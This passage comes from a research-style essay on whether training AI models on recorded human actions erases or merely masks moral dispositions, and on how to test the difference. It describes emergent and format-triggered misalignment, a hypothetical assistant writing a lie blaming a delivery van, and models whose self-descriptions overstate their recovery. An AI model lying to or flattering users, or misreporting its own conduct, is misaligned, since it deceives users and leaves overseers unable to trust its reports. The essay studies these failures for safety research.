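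For the single-round games, however, "normative" meant close to the Nash equilibrium, a set of strategies in which no player could gain by changing only their own. The post-trained models' predictions correlated with it at 0.41 and the base models' at 0.28. In a single round of the Prisoner's Dilemma, each player gains by betraying the other, so the equilibrium is for both to betray, even though both would do better by cooperating. A model can therefore move towards textbook rationality without moving towards good conduct. The study also measured only what the models predicted, not how they would play.

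Shapira and colleagues argue that post-training leaves the relevant knowledge in place and changes which patterns a model expresses, since a general loss of ability would have hurt its predictions everywhere. This reasoning rules out general damage but not a more selective loss. Rewording the prompt didn't bring the post-trained models up to the base models' accuracy. The researchers tried ten wordings on the bargaining and negotiation games, including one that asked for a prediction of what a human would do and another that assigned a selfish character. The base models were still more accurate in 959 of 1,003 comparisons.

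*Post-training makes large language models less human-like* compares base and post-trained models on a much wider range of behavior. Its dataset, Psych-201, contains 25.9 million responses from 208,021 participants in psychology experiments. In one task, people pressed one key if a string of letters such as "seaplane" was a word and another if it wasn't.

The base models predicted these responses better than models trained to follow instructions, by an average of 0.11 standard deviations, and better than models trained to reason step by step, by an average of 0.14. These effects are small, but across four generations of Qwen models the gap for instruction-following versions grew from 0.02 to 0.04, 0.13 and then 0.16, even though the base models kept improving. Telling a model about the participant's age, nationality and other characteristics made almost no difference.

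Most of these experiments have nothing to do with morality, and the gap was widest in tasks about language and reasoning. The study also found some decline in every type of experiment, whereas Shapira and colleagues found that post-trained models did better on lotteries and single-round games. The format may explain part of the disagreement, because Psych-201 presents a participant's whole session as one transcript. Most predictions therefore come with a history of earlier responses, and base models also had the advantage in games with such a history.

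A formula that Shapira and colleagues use shows why the two kinds of training might conflict. In a common form of post-training, which rewards approved answers but penalises distance from the starting model, the best achievable probabilities are

π*(x) ∝ π₀(x) · exp(r(x)/β)

Here π₀(x) is the base model's probability for an answer x, r(x) is the reward for that answer, and β sets how strongly training keeps the model close to the base model. The ∝ means the results must be rescaled to add up to 1.

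Suppose players who have just been cheated take revenge 60% of the time and forgive 40% of the time, and the base model predicts exactly that. Forgiveness earns a reward of 1 and revenge earns 0, with β at 0.5. The weight for forgiveness becomes 0.4 × e² ≈ 2.96, while revenge stays at 0.6. After rescaling, the model gives forgiveness a probability of 83%. Its average reward rises from 0.40 to 0.83, but its average loss in predicting real players also rises, from 0.67 to 1.14 nats.

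Suppose a developer then fine-tunes this model on records of the games. The loss is lowest when the model returns to 60% revenge, which brings the reward back down to 0.40. A model could avoid this trade-off by keeping its forecast of other players separate from its own choice, but neither study tested whether models do this. Fine-tuning on human choices can restore predictive accuracy, as it did for Centaur, which beat its starting model even on new tasks.

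### Revealed preference and its critics

Some would call it a correction if an assistant's moral views shifted towards people's actual conduct. It is easy to write that privacy matters, and people have an interest in looking principled. Actions show how much sleep, money or time someone will give up for a value. A model that has learned mainly from text may have learned a stricter morality than almost anyone lives by, and its advice may be useless as a result. Shaikh and colleagues present it as a strength of their method that it captures what people do rather than what they say they do.

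This is partly right, because traces can reveal burdens that moral writing tends to ignore. If almost nobody reads privacy notices, there is good reason to suspect they are too long, and an assistant could respond by summarising them. The summaries would still serve the same value as the notices, by a different means. The cookie banners described earlier suggest that people often held that value all along, since most users refused tracking when refusing took a single click.

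The opposing view is that moral beliefs are standards, and people can fall short of a standard without giving it up. Someone who lies to a friend and feels ashamed still believes in honesty, and the shame is evidence of that belief. On this view, we can learn how hard honesty is by counting lies, but not whether it is right. Armstrong and Mindermann connect their theorem to the same long-standing philosophical point, that no description of how things are can by itself establish how they ought to be.

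This view has a weakness too, because it can protect any professed belief from evidence. If a man says for thirty years that he values his children's company but never once chooses it, his friends may fairly doubt him. Experience can also improve the views people endorse. For example, someone who has cared for a dying parent may come to reject a rule they used to defend. An assistant that kept every moral view in its pretraining text would miss such changes.

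The standards people endorse also change. In *Moral Change or Noise?*, Keswani, Cousins and colleagues (2025) asked people which of two hypothetical patients should receive a kidney. The patients differed in features such as number of dependents, years on the waiting list and history of violent crime. Each session contained 60 choices, and six of the pairs came up twice in every session. The researchers analysed responses from the 404 participants who gave valid answers in at least three sessions over up to two weeks.

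On average, participants changed their answer to the same pair between 6% and 20% of the time, depending on the pair. They changed it more often when the decision was hard, with several considerations on each side. Models trained to predict the answers had error rates 5 to 16 percentage points higher for the least consistent participants than for the most consistent ones.

These were considered answers to hypothetical questions, with no temptation involved, so weakness of will can't explain the changes. Some participants came to rely on fewer features as the sessions went on. They may have grown tired, or worked out what mattered to them. Keswani and colleagues could not tell which from the choices alone, and conclude that researchers need to ask people for their reasons.

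Whether a shift in an assistant's views is an error therefore depends on why people acted, and click data doesn't record those reasons. Tom and Priya produce the same records, which lead to the same gradient steps and the same change in the assistant's advice. If the assistant stops recommending that people read long notices, its advice becomes better for Tom and worse for Priya.

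## What counts as overwriting, and how to test for it

Suppose a user dents a neighbor's car and asks an assistant for help writing a note that blames a delivery van. The original model objected and offered to draft an apology. After a year of training on behavioral data, the assistant simply writes the false note. Its answer has changed, but at least four different changes inside the model could explain that:

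- The objection to lying may be erased, or in other words overwritten.
- It may only be masked, so that a different prompt or a little retraining would bring it back.
- Another persona may be active more often. The model can still speak as an honest adviser, but it usually answers as a fixer who does whatever the client wants.
- The model may be incoherent. It no longer follows requests well enough to register that the note is false.

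The third case is a kind of masking, since the honest adviser is still available, but it is broader than simple masking. A model that has become a fixer would probably also flatter its client and hide its own mistakes, while simple masking could affect only lying. The four cases can also occur together.

### Scoring coherence separately

It makes sense to check for incoherence first, because the other tests mean little if the model can't answer coherently. A judge, usually another language model, rates each answer separately for coherence and honesty. If the answers are muddled, the missing objection is poor evidence about honesty. If the model writes a clear and convincing lie, its behavior really has changed, and the other three explanations remain possible.

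*Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues, 2026) rated answers from 104 fine-tuned models for coherence and alignment, each from 0 to 100, and counted an answer as misaligned only if it scored above 50 for coherence and below 30 for alignment. It also tested the models' knowledge, arithmetic and instruction-following. Ministral-3-14B showed the largest increase in bad behavior but also lost almost 7 percentage points on these tests, so some of the increase may reflect lost ability.

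Excluding incoherent answers can be misleading. In the same experiments, the share of coherent answers from Qwen3-8B fell by about 27 percentage points on average. The remaining answers may not be typical, particularly if a model becomes incoherent mainly when a request is morally awkward.

### Prompting in another format

The next test presents the same request in a different form, without changing the model's weights. If the model's objection returns, training has not erased it.

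*Does Capability Transfer to Subjective Behavior* (2026) reports a test of this kind on GPT-5, which was quicker than GPT-4.1 to give unrequested advice. By default, GPT-5 scored 5.91 for restraint and GPT-4.1 scored 8.27, but GPT-5's score rose to 9.32 when the prompt told it not to advise unless asked. So GPT-5 had kept the ability to hold back. But it may only have been following instructions, and a test that told the assistant to object to lies would have the same weakness. A fairer prompt would change the format or language of the request without mentioning honesty, for example by putting it in an email thread.

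Failing to recover a disposition is weaker evidence than recovering it, because nobody can try every prompt. *A Lie Detector Test for Language Models* (2026) classes an ability as erased if no prompt, password or trigger recovers it, but acknowledges that light fine-tuning can bring some of it back. An ability that returns after light fine-tuning was masked rather than overwritten.

Changing the format of a prompt can also expose bad behavior in a model that seems fine. In *Conditional misalignment*, Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned GPT-4o on a mixture of 90% insecure code and 10% ordinary helpful conversation. Fewer than 0.4% of its answers to standard questions were misaligned, but the rate was 25% when the prompt asked for the answers as a Python string, which resembled the code in the training data. Similarly, an assistant trained on click logs might object to lying in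 conversation but not when a request is laid out like a log. No one has tested this with records of human actions.

### Steering internal activity

As a model processes text, its units produce patterns of activity, and researchers can link some of these patterns to particular kinds of content or character. Steering means strengthening or weakening such a pattern while the model runs. If weakening the pattern for a ruthless character restores the model's objection to lying, the honest character was still present and the ruthless one had been suppressing it.

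*Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025) identifies a "toxic persona" pattern whose activity tracks a model's misalignment scores as retraining lowers them. *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features* (2026) reports steering experiments on models fine-tuned on bad medical, legal or security-related data. In a Llama model trained on the medical data, strengthening a pattern associated with the assistant role cut misaligned answers from 22.92% to 1.67%. Steering did not make the models more coherent, which suggests it acted on something other than general damage.

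If steering fails, the honest character may be gone, or the researchers may have chosen the wrong pattern. Some of the patterns that were best at causing misalignment in healthy models did nothing to reverse it in misaligned ones. Success can also be misleading, because strong enough steering might produce honest-sounding answers in a model that never had the disposition. Researchers could check this by steering a comparison model that had never objected to lying.

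Fine-tuning may also leave no intact character to return to. Costa and Vicente (2026), in *Persona-Model Collapse in Emergent Misalignment*, had models answer a moral questionnaire ten times as each of 100 different people. After fine-tuning on insecure code, GPT-4o chose the lowest or highest rating 73% of the time, up from 19%. It also answered the same question less consistently when playing the same character. Yet it could still look up numbers in a table without error, and its score on a general knowledge test did not clearly decline.

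Costa and Vicente conclude that such training damages a model's ability to represent distinct characters and changes which one it favors. But part of the effect comes from fine-tuning in general, since GPT-4o also chose extreme ratings 48% of the time after training on secure code.

### Brief retraining

The last test is to teach the disposition again and see how quickly the model learns it. Fast relearning suggests that some of the disposition survived. But the speed needs a baseline, because a capable model that never had the disposition might also learn to object to lies from a few examples.

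Zhou (2026), in *Binding-Specific Relearning Savings for Test-Time Continual Learning*, tests for overwriting of factual knowledge. A small model learned some invented facts. For others, it saw the same names and possible answers but never the fact connecting them. Zhou then trained it on about 3,000 new facts until it had partly forgotten the first group, and then taught it both groups. In all three runs, it improved faster on the facts it had once known. Relearning them took about 18% fewer updates than learning entirely new facts.

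To test the assistant, researchers would compare it with a similar model that had never objected to lying. If the assistant relearned the objection clearly faster than that model, the objection was masked. If it needed just as much training, erasure would be the better explanation. An advantage as small as 18% would be easy to miss without a careful comparison, and the advantage might be larger or smaller for a moral disposition than for a fact. Zhou cites earlier work that attributes much apparent forgetting to models losing their grasp of the task. Some researchers call this spurious forgetting and have also reported it in robot models.

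The retraining examples should leave out the answers to the test questions. *Don't Forget Your Embeddings* (2026) describes retraining a model this way, on paragraphs about a deleted concept. If the model can then answer the questions, the information was suppressed, not removed. Similarly, researchers could retrain the assistant on objections to theft and then ask it about lying.

Several things can still make the result misleading:

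- The form of the examples matters. In experiments reported in *Rethinking Benign Relearning* (2026), text with similar sentence structure quickly revived forgotten words, while text on the same topic sometimes revived nothing. A negative result may only mean that the examples had the wrong form.
- Apparent recovery can depend on something trivial. Rao, Gong and colleagues (2026), in *An Emergent Mirage*, found that about 40 examples of good financial advice seemed to cure a model trained on risky advice, and that the cure withstood further risky training. But the good answers were much longer than the risky ones. Once the researchers matched the lengths, the model became misaligned again when they retrained it on risky advice.
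- Recovery can be incomplete in ways that standard questions miss. Dubiński and colleagues gave a GPT-4o model trained on insecure code 10,000 examples of good conversation. Misaligned answers almost disappeared on standard questions, but were about ten times as common, at 0.41%, when the prompt resembled the code.
- A broken model can look like one that has forgotten. Zhou could make the two groups of facts almost indistinguishable only by training so aggressively that the model stopped working, and excluded that result.

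### A model's account of its own recovery

Asking the model whether it still objects to lying would be much easier. In *Emergently Misaligned Language Models Show Behavioral Self-Awareness That Shifts With Subsequent Realignment*, Vaugrante, Weckauff and Hagendorff (2026) compared what models said about themselves with how they behaved. They fine-tuned three sizes of GPT-4.1 on 800 wrong answers to trivia questions, which made the models broadly harmful, and then fine-tuned them on correct answers to the same questions.

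At each stage, they scored the models' answers to 320 provocative requests, keeping the worst of ten answers to each. They also asked the models what they would prefer to do in various situations, and whether they were good or evil, honest or dishonest, and so on. The table gives average scores for the three sizes, on a scale from 0 (harmless) to 1 (harmful).

| Measure | After wrong answers | After correct answers |
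|---|---|---|
| Harmfulness of replies | 0.71 | 0.43 |
| Stated intentions | 0.92 | 0.09 |
| Self-description | 0.62 | 0.14 |

The models' self-descriptions moved in the right direction both times, but they improved more than the behavior did. The full-sized model's replies recovered well, from 0.80 to 0.18. The two smaller models described themselves as mostly harmless while still giving many harmful replies, so a developer who relied on self-description would have concluded too early that they had recovered.

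Vaugrante and colleagues also gave the models a moral foundations questionnaire, which covers care, equality, proportionality, loyalty, purity and authority. They scaled the scores so that −0.5 meant full agreement with the original model's main leaning and +0.5 meant the opposite. The average score rose from −0.17 to 0.09 after training on wrong trivia answers, then fell to −0.30 after retraining on correct ones, so the retrained models held the original leaning more strongly than the original models did.

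When the researchers used insecure code to cause the misalignment, the average moved the other way, from −0.17 to −0.29, even though the models had become more harmful. The researchers attribute some of this inconsistency to ambiguous questions. A moral questionnaire can therefore detect a change without showing whether conduct has improved or worsened.

Correct trivia answers contain no moral instruction, so the full-sized model's recovery suggests that its good conduct had been masked or displaced by another persona. The study had no comparison model that lacked good conduct from the start, and its training data were not human actions. The study is therefore indirect evidence about what click logs would do.

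### Measuring drift and its margin of error

All these tests compare answers from before and after training, but a model's answers vary even when its weights stay the same. Kaplan (2026), in *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models*, measures this variation. The instrument has 30 questions on self-interest, such as whether the model declines resources it doesn't need, and 30 on whether it accepts being stopped or modified. Each of these comes in six wordings. Another 35 items are harmful requests that the model should refuse.

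Kaplan had every model answer all the questions twice. Any difference between a model's two sets of answers is noise, so a sound method should rarely find a significant one. On self-interest, it found one in 2 of 40 cases, as expected by chance. Most of the noise came from the models' own randomness, and only 2% to 16% came from the language model that classified the answers. Adding questions would therefore improve the measurement more than using a better classifier.

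The smallest change that the instrument has an 80% chance of detecting is

D = 2.8 × SE

where SE is the standard error, the typical size of the error in the measured change. The standard error shrinks with the square root of the number of questions, so detecting a change half as large takes four times as many. With 30 questions on self-interest, D ranged from about 3 percentage points for a model that nearly always answered well to about 11 for a less consistent one. If the assistant's rate of objecting to lies fell by two points on a test of this size, the fall could easily be noise.

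To produce drift of known strength, Kaplan fine-tuned Qwen3.5-9B on 6,000 medical answers and varied the share that were subtly harmful. The model can reason in writing before it answers, and Kaplan tested it with this setting on and off. The table shows the change in the share of well-behaved answers on self-interest, in percentage points, compared with a version trained only on correct advice.

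| Harmful share of training data | 25% | 50% | 75% | 90% | 100% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reasoning on | 0.0 | −0.9 | −1.2 | −8.7 | −12.1 |
| Reasoning off | −4.7 | −15.0 | −30.4 | −36.1 | −42.9 |

A model trained on data that was three-quarters harmful advice looked unchanged when tested with reasoning on, but its score dropped 30 points with reasoning off. In a separate run, just 256 tokens of reasoning hid most of the drop, reducing it from about 21 points to 5. Fewer than 2% of the model's replies combined misaligned reasoning with a well-behaved answer, so it didn't seem to be concealing bad intentions.

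Of the four outcomes, this is masking, because the good disposition disappeared when the model answered immediately and reappeared when it reasoned first. Such an assistant might object to the note about the delivery van when it reasons first, but write it immediately in a cheaper version of the product that skips the reasoning. Kaplan suggests that the training, which contained no reasoning, may have mainly changed the model's immediate answers. Click logs usually contain no reasoning either, so training on them could produce the same split, but the experiment covered only harmful advice and two small models.

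Kaplan also measured the model's internal activity, which changed steadily with the share of harmful advice, even when reasoning hid the change in behavior. But fine-tuning on correct advice alone also shifted the reading for power-seeking, without making the model's behavior worse. This shift was about twice as large as the additional shift from harmful content. To interpret such a reading, researchers therefore need to compare it with one from a model that has had the same amount of harmless training.

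### Why one overall score fails

Before settling on these questions, Kaplan ran a broader set covering seven dispositions. After harmful training, the overall score fell by 2.6 points, which was within the noise. Good answers on self-interest had fallen by about 18 points, but the other questions diluted the change in the overall score. Because a result chosen for being large is often partly luck, Kaplan then wrote new questions on self-interest. The drop on those was still 12 points.

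Domingues and colleagues show how common the problem is. Their benchmark scores eight behaviors separately: toxic content, hostility to humanity, help with weapons of mass destruction, other dangerous content, deception, discrimination, invented facts and flattery. It has 3,202 test items and leaves out those on the same subject as the fine-tuning data. For each behavior, the score is

Δ = (r′ − r) / (1 − r)

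where r is the rate of bad answers before fine-tuning and r′ the rate afterwards. The score gives the increase as a share of the largest increase possible. If a model deceived 50% of the time and now does so 70% of the time, Δ is 0.2/0.5, or 0.4.

Averaged over 13 fine-tuning datasets, Gemma-4-31B had an overall score of only 0.079 but a deception score of 0.425. The low overall score hides how much more deceptive the model became after fine-tuning. The formula exaggerates the change, because models already gave bad answers to the deception questions 46% to 70% of the time before fine-tuning. Even so, the increase was probably between 13 and 23 percentage points.

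Most research on emergent misalignment instead uses the share of bad answers to eight open-ended questions. This rate is a reasonable guide to the overall amount of change, since it has a 0.84 correlation with the benchmark's average, but a poor guide to which behaviors changed. Among 1,317 pairs of fine-tuned models with identical rates, the typical pair differed by 0.28 on at least one behavior, about four times what measurement error would produce. Models trained on insecure code averaged zero on the eight questions, even though they shifted by 0.18 on discrimination. A test of whether the assistant lies therefore has to report lying separately from other behaviors.

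### Following a stance through training

*Value Drifts* describes a way to find out when a model changes during post-training, which comparing only its first and last versions can't show. The researchers saved the model at regular intervals and had each saved version answer 550 questions on 11 topics, such as immigration and abortion, five times each. Another model then estimated the probability that each answer supported the topic, opposed it or was neutral.

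The researchers calculate two quantities from these estimates. Drift magnitude is the probability of a stance at the end of training minus its probability at the start. Drift time is the fraction of training that passes before that probability comes close to its highest or lowest point. When they fine-tuned a small Llama model on real conversations with a chatbot, the probability of a neutral answer on immigration rose by 0.38 and came close to its peak after 9% of training. Fine-tuning on a different set of instructions raised that probability by 0.01.

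The same method could track nightly changes in the assistant's objection to lying. A sudden fall would suggest that the records used that night caused it, while a slow decline would suggest a gradual effect of the whole log. The method would not distinguish erasure from masking unless researchers also ran the other tests on the saved versions. *Value Drifts* also measures only stated positions, not conduct.

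The saved versions need to be close together. When Zhou tested the model at widely spaced points, forgetting seemed deepest after 250 steps. With more frequent tests, Zhou found the low point at around 100 steps, where the advantage of the learned facts was only about a third as large. The model then partly recovered without seeing those facts again.

Even frequent testing can't guarantee that a model will stay aligned after its next update. *Hair-Trigger Alignment* (Bakman, Yaldiz and colleagues, 2026) proves that a model can pass every test of its outward behavior and still become misaligned after a single harmless update.

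## How new training interferes with old learning

In 1989 the psychologists Michael McCloskey and Neal Cohen taught a small neural network to add one to other numbers, and then taught it to add two. As the network learned the second set of sums, it lost the first. McCloskey and Cohen called this catastrophic interference, and most researchers now call it catastrophic forgetting. Early on, researchers tried to prevent it by keeping a network's weights from changing too much. Today's language models rarely lose everything they learned in pretraining, as *Retaining by Doing* notes, but they often get worse at earlier tasks when developers train them on new ones.

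### One shared weight

Forgetting happens because the same weights serve many tasks, while the gradient on new data depends only on the new data. Suppose a single weight, w, controls both an assistant's advice about privacy notices and its predictions of what users will do with them. The text it learned from favors w = 1, which stands for reading the notice. The click log favors w = 0, which stands for dismissing it. The two losses are

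text: ½(w − 1)²  behavior: ½w²

Training on text brings w to 1. The gradient of the behavior loss is w, so each later step on the click log moves w closer to 0. With a step size of 0.1, w falls to 0.35 after 10 steps and to 0.005 after 50. The text loss rises from 0 to almost 0.5 over the same steps, but the training program never calculates it, so it does nothing to slow the decline.

If the program instead trains on both equally, the combined gradient is (w − 1) + w, which is zero at w = 0.5. The assistant ends up halfway between the two, with a loss of 0.125 on each. Replay mixes earlier text into later training for this reason.

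*A Quantitative Characterization of Forgetting in Post-Training* (2026) proves a similar result for a model that mixes an old pattern with a new one. Let β be the share of its output that follows the old pattern. When the model is trained to imitate only new examples, the loss is lowest at β = 0 and rises with β. If the two patterns don't overlap, the extra loss is −log(1 − β), or about 1.39 nats when β is 0.75. The model has room for both patterns, but any probability it leaves on the old one makes the new examples less likely. Training in this theorem changes only how often the model uses the old pattern, not the pattern itself, so this kind of forgetting is closer to masking than to overwriting.

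### Interference and conflict

In the one-weight example, the text and the log conflict. They give different answers for the same situation, so no value of w satisfies both. Interference occurs when a model could store both answers, but training on one damages the other.

With a second weight, v, that is active only when the input is a click log, the program can meet both targets, but training on one can still interfere with the other. The assistant's advice depends on w alone and should equal 1, while its prediction of a click is w + v and should equal 0. Training on text and clicks together would find the solution that satisfies both, w = 1 and v = −1. But if the program starts from w = 1 and v = 0 and trains on clicks alone, the gradient is the same for both weights, so they fall together until w = 0.5 and v = −0.5. The prediction is then correct, but the advice has fallen to 0.5, halfway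 towards dismissing the notice.

The gap between what people do and what they endorse causes only interference if the model can tell a forecast from a recommendation, but it causes conflict if the two look alike. They would look alike if a training record showed a notice followed by the word "dismiss", in the same format the assistant uses to choose its own actions. Adding a label such as "this user's next action" would give the model a context for the new answer, much as v does in the example.

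Context can let a model keep both answers, but doesn't guarantee that it will. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2026) describes an experiment in which a model learned to follow routes through city streets using compass directions. Before this training, the model chose the correct move 80.8% of the time in a version of the task that used left and right. After it imitated examples with compass directions, its accuracy on that version fell to 1.3%. Training a model on the compass task with reinforcement learning instead raised that accuracy to 91.8%. The two versions used different moves, so the model didn't have to lose the old skill to learn the new one.

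New training may damage old learning more when it contradicts something the model has learned than when it only adds to it. Clemente, Ben Houidi and colleagues (2025), in *In Praise of Stubbornness*, taught a small GPT-2 model 2,000 facts and then 1,000 new ones that contradicted nothing. The model still answered about 93% of the original questions correctly. In another experiment, they followed the new facts with updates that contradicted them. Accuracy on the original 2,000 facts, which were unrelated to the updates, fell below 60%, even when the researchers contradicted only 10 to 100 facts. Restricting the changes to rarely used parts of the network had helped when the new facts contradicted nothing, but it didn't prevent this damage.

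With ordinary fine-tuning, the model needed about twice as many passes through the data to learn the contradictory facts, which could account for some of the harm, but the damage also appeared with LoRA under identical training settings. Clemente and colleagues suggest that models should keep both versions of a fact along with its context, as people remember that Pluto used to count as a planet. They also ask whether trying to change a model's values would cause similar damage, which their experiments don't address. Their models were small and old by current standards, and the facts were simple ones, such as a person's native language.

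Diao, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Entropy-Adaptive Fine-Tuning*, found a related effect in newer models. They looked for words in the training answers that the model considered unlikely while being nearly certain of a different word. They measure certainty by entropy:

H = −Σ p log p

The sum runs over the possible next words, and H is low when one of them has almost all the probability. A model that gives 99% to opening the privacy policy and 1% to dismissing the notice has an entropy of about 0.06 nats, compared with 0.69 if the two were equally likely. If the training data then showed a person dismissing the notice, that example would be what Diao and colleagues call a confident conflict.

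Excluding words that ranked in the lowest 15% on both probability and entropy from training almost eliminated forgetting on the benchmarks tested. A gentler version multiplies each word's loss by the model's entropy, so that a word counts for little when the model confidently predicts a different one. A Qwen model with 4 billion weights lost 4.6 points on general tests after ordinary fine-tuning on mathematics, but only 1.0 with the gentler method, and it did about equally well at mathematics.

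This method would suit a click log poorly, because the records that contradict the model's confident expectations also contain the most information about how people differ from them. Giving those records less weight would protect the assistant's advice but make its forecasts less accurate.

Some dispositions may survive interference better than others. *Early Data Exposure Improves Robustness to Subsequent Fine-Tuning* (2026) fine-tuned a post-trained model on chemistry text and measured how much worse it became at predicting 50,000 of its post-training examples. The more familiar an example had been to the base model, the less the model forgot it. If moral views behave the same way, a common one such as "don't steal" should last longer than a rule that first appeared in post-training.

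### Predicting forgetting from the new task

Testing a model on everything it used to know is impossible, so it would be useful if divergence on the new task predicted forgetting, as Shenfeld and colleagues claim. Their measure is the average of

KL(π₀ ‖ π)

over inputs from that task, where π₀ is the original model and π the trained one.

The researchers first tested the idea on a network small enough to train many times. It learned from 500 pictures of handwritten digits and 500 of clothing. In the digit task, which they call ParityMNIST, an answer counted as correct if it was odd or even to match the digit shown, so 0, 2, 4, 6 and 8 were all acceptable for a picture of a 4. They then trained the network further on digits only and measured how much worse it became at recognising clothing.

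Because several answers are acceptable, two networks can be equally accurate but differ from the original by different amounts. Suppose the original network divides its guesses equally among the five even digits when it sees a 4. Every guess is already correct, so the network doesn't need to change. If imitation teaches it to answer 0 with a probability of 96% and each other even digit with 1%, the divergence is about 2.08 nats. One set of imitation labels in the experiment used 0 for every even digit and 1 for every odd one, whereas reinforcement learning rewarded any digit of the correct parity.

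A single curve based on the KL divergence accounted for 96% of the variation in forgetting, whichever training method the researchers used. Three measures of how far the weights had moved accounted for only 34% to 58%. The researchers also calculated which correct labels were closest to the network's existing answers. Training the network to imitate those labels caused even less forgetting than reinforcement learning did, which suggests that the distance to the target matters more than the training algorithm.

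The language-model experiments used a Qwen model with 3 billion weights, which learned mathematics, chemistry or the use of software tools. Reinforcement learning improved performance on these tasks with little loss elsewhere, while imitation reached similar results only with substantial forgetting. The curve accounted for 71% of the variation here. Larger versions of the model, with 7 billion and 14 billion weights, had no better trade-off under imitation.

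Reinforcement learning might cause less forgetting because the model trains on its own outputs or because it also learns from wrong answers. Shenfeld and colleagues tested these two explanations by comparing four methods on the chemistry questions. Models trained on their own outputs forgot less, whether or not the training included wrong answers. In the simplest of these methods, the model answered questions and then imitated only its correct answers. *Reinforcement Learning via Self-Distillation* (2026) also found that a model forgot less when it learned from its own attempts than when it imitated successful answers from a teacher version of itself.

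A model already assigns fairly high probability to its own outputs, so training on them mostly changes how often it produces answers it already gives. Suppose a quarter of its answers to a question are correct, and training leaves only those, in their original proportions. The divergence from the new distribution to the old is −log 0.25, or about 1.39 nats. Shenfeld and colleagues prove that no other distribution containing only correct answers is closer to the old one. They acknowledge that they cannot explain why a larger shift on the new task should damage old abilities, and that this relationship may not hold for the largest models.

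### Where the prediction fails

*Retaining by Doing* also found that imitation causes more forgetting than reinforcement learning, but it found a weaker link between forgetting and KL divergence. The researchers trained Llama and Qwen models on instruction-following, general knowledge or arithmetic, then measured the average loss of accuracy on other tasks. Two of those tasks tested how the models handled harmful requests, which is closer to moral conduct than the benchmarks Shenfeld and colleagues used. However, the average doesn't show how much of the loss occurred on those two tasks.

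The table gives results for the two smallest models after training on general knowledge. The first row for each model shows results when it imitated correct answers it had produced before training began, and the second shows results when it imitated a much larger model.

| Model and training | KL divergence from the original | Accuracy lost on other tasks, in points |
|---|---|---|
| Llama, own earlier answers | 39.3 | 34.6 |
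| Llama, larger model's answers | 48.4 | 28.9 |
| Llama, reinforcement learning | 4.1 | 0.3 |
| Qwen, own earlier answers | 3.0 | 14.0 |
| Qwen, larger model's answers | 9.2 | 11.9 |
| Qwen, reinforcement learning | 0.4 | 0.5 |

Reinforcement learning produced the smallest divergence and the least forgetting in both models. But of the two kinds of imitation, the one with the larger divergence caused less forgetting. The correlation between divergence and forgetting was 0.52 across all the tasks and methods the researchers compared for these models, so divergence accounted for about 27% of the variation in forgetting. They estimated each divergence from only 100 examples, so measurement error may have weakened the correlation.

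*Updating Parametric Knowledge with Context Distillation Retains Post-Training Capabilities* (2026) found a moderate positive correlation between divergence in outputs and forgetting on one dataset and often a negative one on another, but it had only six runs for each combination of model and task. *Mechanistic origins of catastrophic forgetting* (2026) found that, in a Qwen model, imitation disrupted more of the internal circuits behind earlier abilities than reinforcement learning did. The paper suggests that this damage may help explain forgetting where divergence in outputs does not.

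Luo, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *RL Forgets! Towards Continual Policy Optimization*, offer a reason for the mixed results. They trained models that handle both images and text on a series of tasks, including navigation, puzzles and financial charts, and found that reinforcement learning also caused catastrophic forgetting. They argue that divergence on the new task can predict forgetting only when the old and new tasks are similar. What matters is divergence on the old task, and they prove a limit on the damage:

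change in average score ≤ B √(H · KL / 2)

B is the range of possible scores, H is the maximum length of an answer, and KL is the average divergence per word on the old task. Suppose the assistant answers questions about privacy notices with a single word and scores 1 for good advice and 0 for bad. If the divergence on those questions is 0.02 nats, its average score can change by at most 0.1. A large divergence on click predictions doesn't show how much the advice has changed, so developers who want to know should measure the divergence on requests for advice.

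### People's actions and the model's own outputs

These findings suggest that imitating action traces should change a model more than training on its own outputs. The traces come from people, so they can include actions to which the model assigned very low probability. Training on a click log also counts only the recorded action as correct, whereas a mathematics question has many acceptable solutions, and a model can learn one close to what it would have written.

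The evidence for this inference is indirect. The language-model experiments mostly trained models to imitate other language models, not people, and mostly tested knowledge and skills. A base model may also predict people's actions better than it predicts another model's answers. Centaur's loss, for example, fell by only 0.14 nats per response when it was trained on millions of human choices. Such training could shift a finished assistant more, since post-training tends to make models worse at predicting people.

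Training on the model's own outputs can also cause forgetting. In *Retaining by Doing*, models forgot a great deal when trained to imitate answers they had generated before training began, but little or not at all when they generated new answers at the start of each pass through the data. In a simulation, reinforcement learning caused forgetting once the target was far enough from the model's starting point, as it might be if users behave very differently from the model's predictions.

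The largest challenge to the inference comes from Piskorz, Berthon and van der Schaar (2026), in *On-Policy or Off-Policy Learning?*. They had small models learn from larger ones and varied only which model wrote the training answers. Either the larger model wrote them, or the small model wrote its own and the larger one supplied its probabilities for every possible next word.

Forgetting depended little on who wrote the answers and much more on the learning rate, which sets the size of each training step. Average scores on seven other benchmarks changed by at most 1.3 points at the lower rate but fell by 11.2 to 14.0 points at a rate five times higher. The small models learned the new task about equally well at both rates when trained with a loss that favored covering all of the larger model's likely answers. On this evidence, a developer could limit the forgetting caused by training on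 a click log by using a lower learning rate.

*Retaining by Doing* reports a less encouraging result for lower learning rates, which reduced forgetting but also made models learn the new task less well. The training signal may explain the difference. In the experiments by Piskorz and colleagues, the small model learned from a full set of probabilities supplied by a larger model from the same family. A click log supplies a single action at a time, which is closer to the conditions in *Retaining by Doing*.

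Action predictors trained by reinforcement learning are harder to classify. The phone model that Shaikh and colleagues built is rewarded for predictions that match what users did, but it writes out its reasoning before each one, so it trains on its own outputs. The reasoning can stay close to the model's usual wording because many lines of reasoning lead to the same prediction, but the prediction still has to match people's behavior.

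Rewarding matches can even move a model further than imitation would. Take again the players who respond to being cheated with revenge 60% of the time, and suppose the original model gives revenge and forgiveness a probability of 50% each. Imitation works best at 60% revenge, a divergence of only 0.02 nats from the original. Now suppose the model instead earns 1 for a correct prediction and 0 for a wrong one. If it predicts revenge with probability p, its average reward is

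0.6p + 0.4(1 − p) = 0.4 + 0.2p

The reward is highest when the model always predicts revenge. When p reaches 99%, the divergence is about 1.61 nats. A developer who chose reinforcement learning to protect the assistant's moral views could end up with a model that has moved further from the original and overestimates how vengeful people are.

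## What happened to models trained on recorded actions

Most experiments on forgetting train models on text, much of which comes from other models. Fewer use sequences of actions, which is closer to how an assistant would learn from click logs. These studies are more relevant to such an assistant when people performed the actions and the researchers measured moral dispositions.

### Robots that learn from human demonstrations

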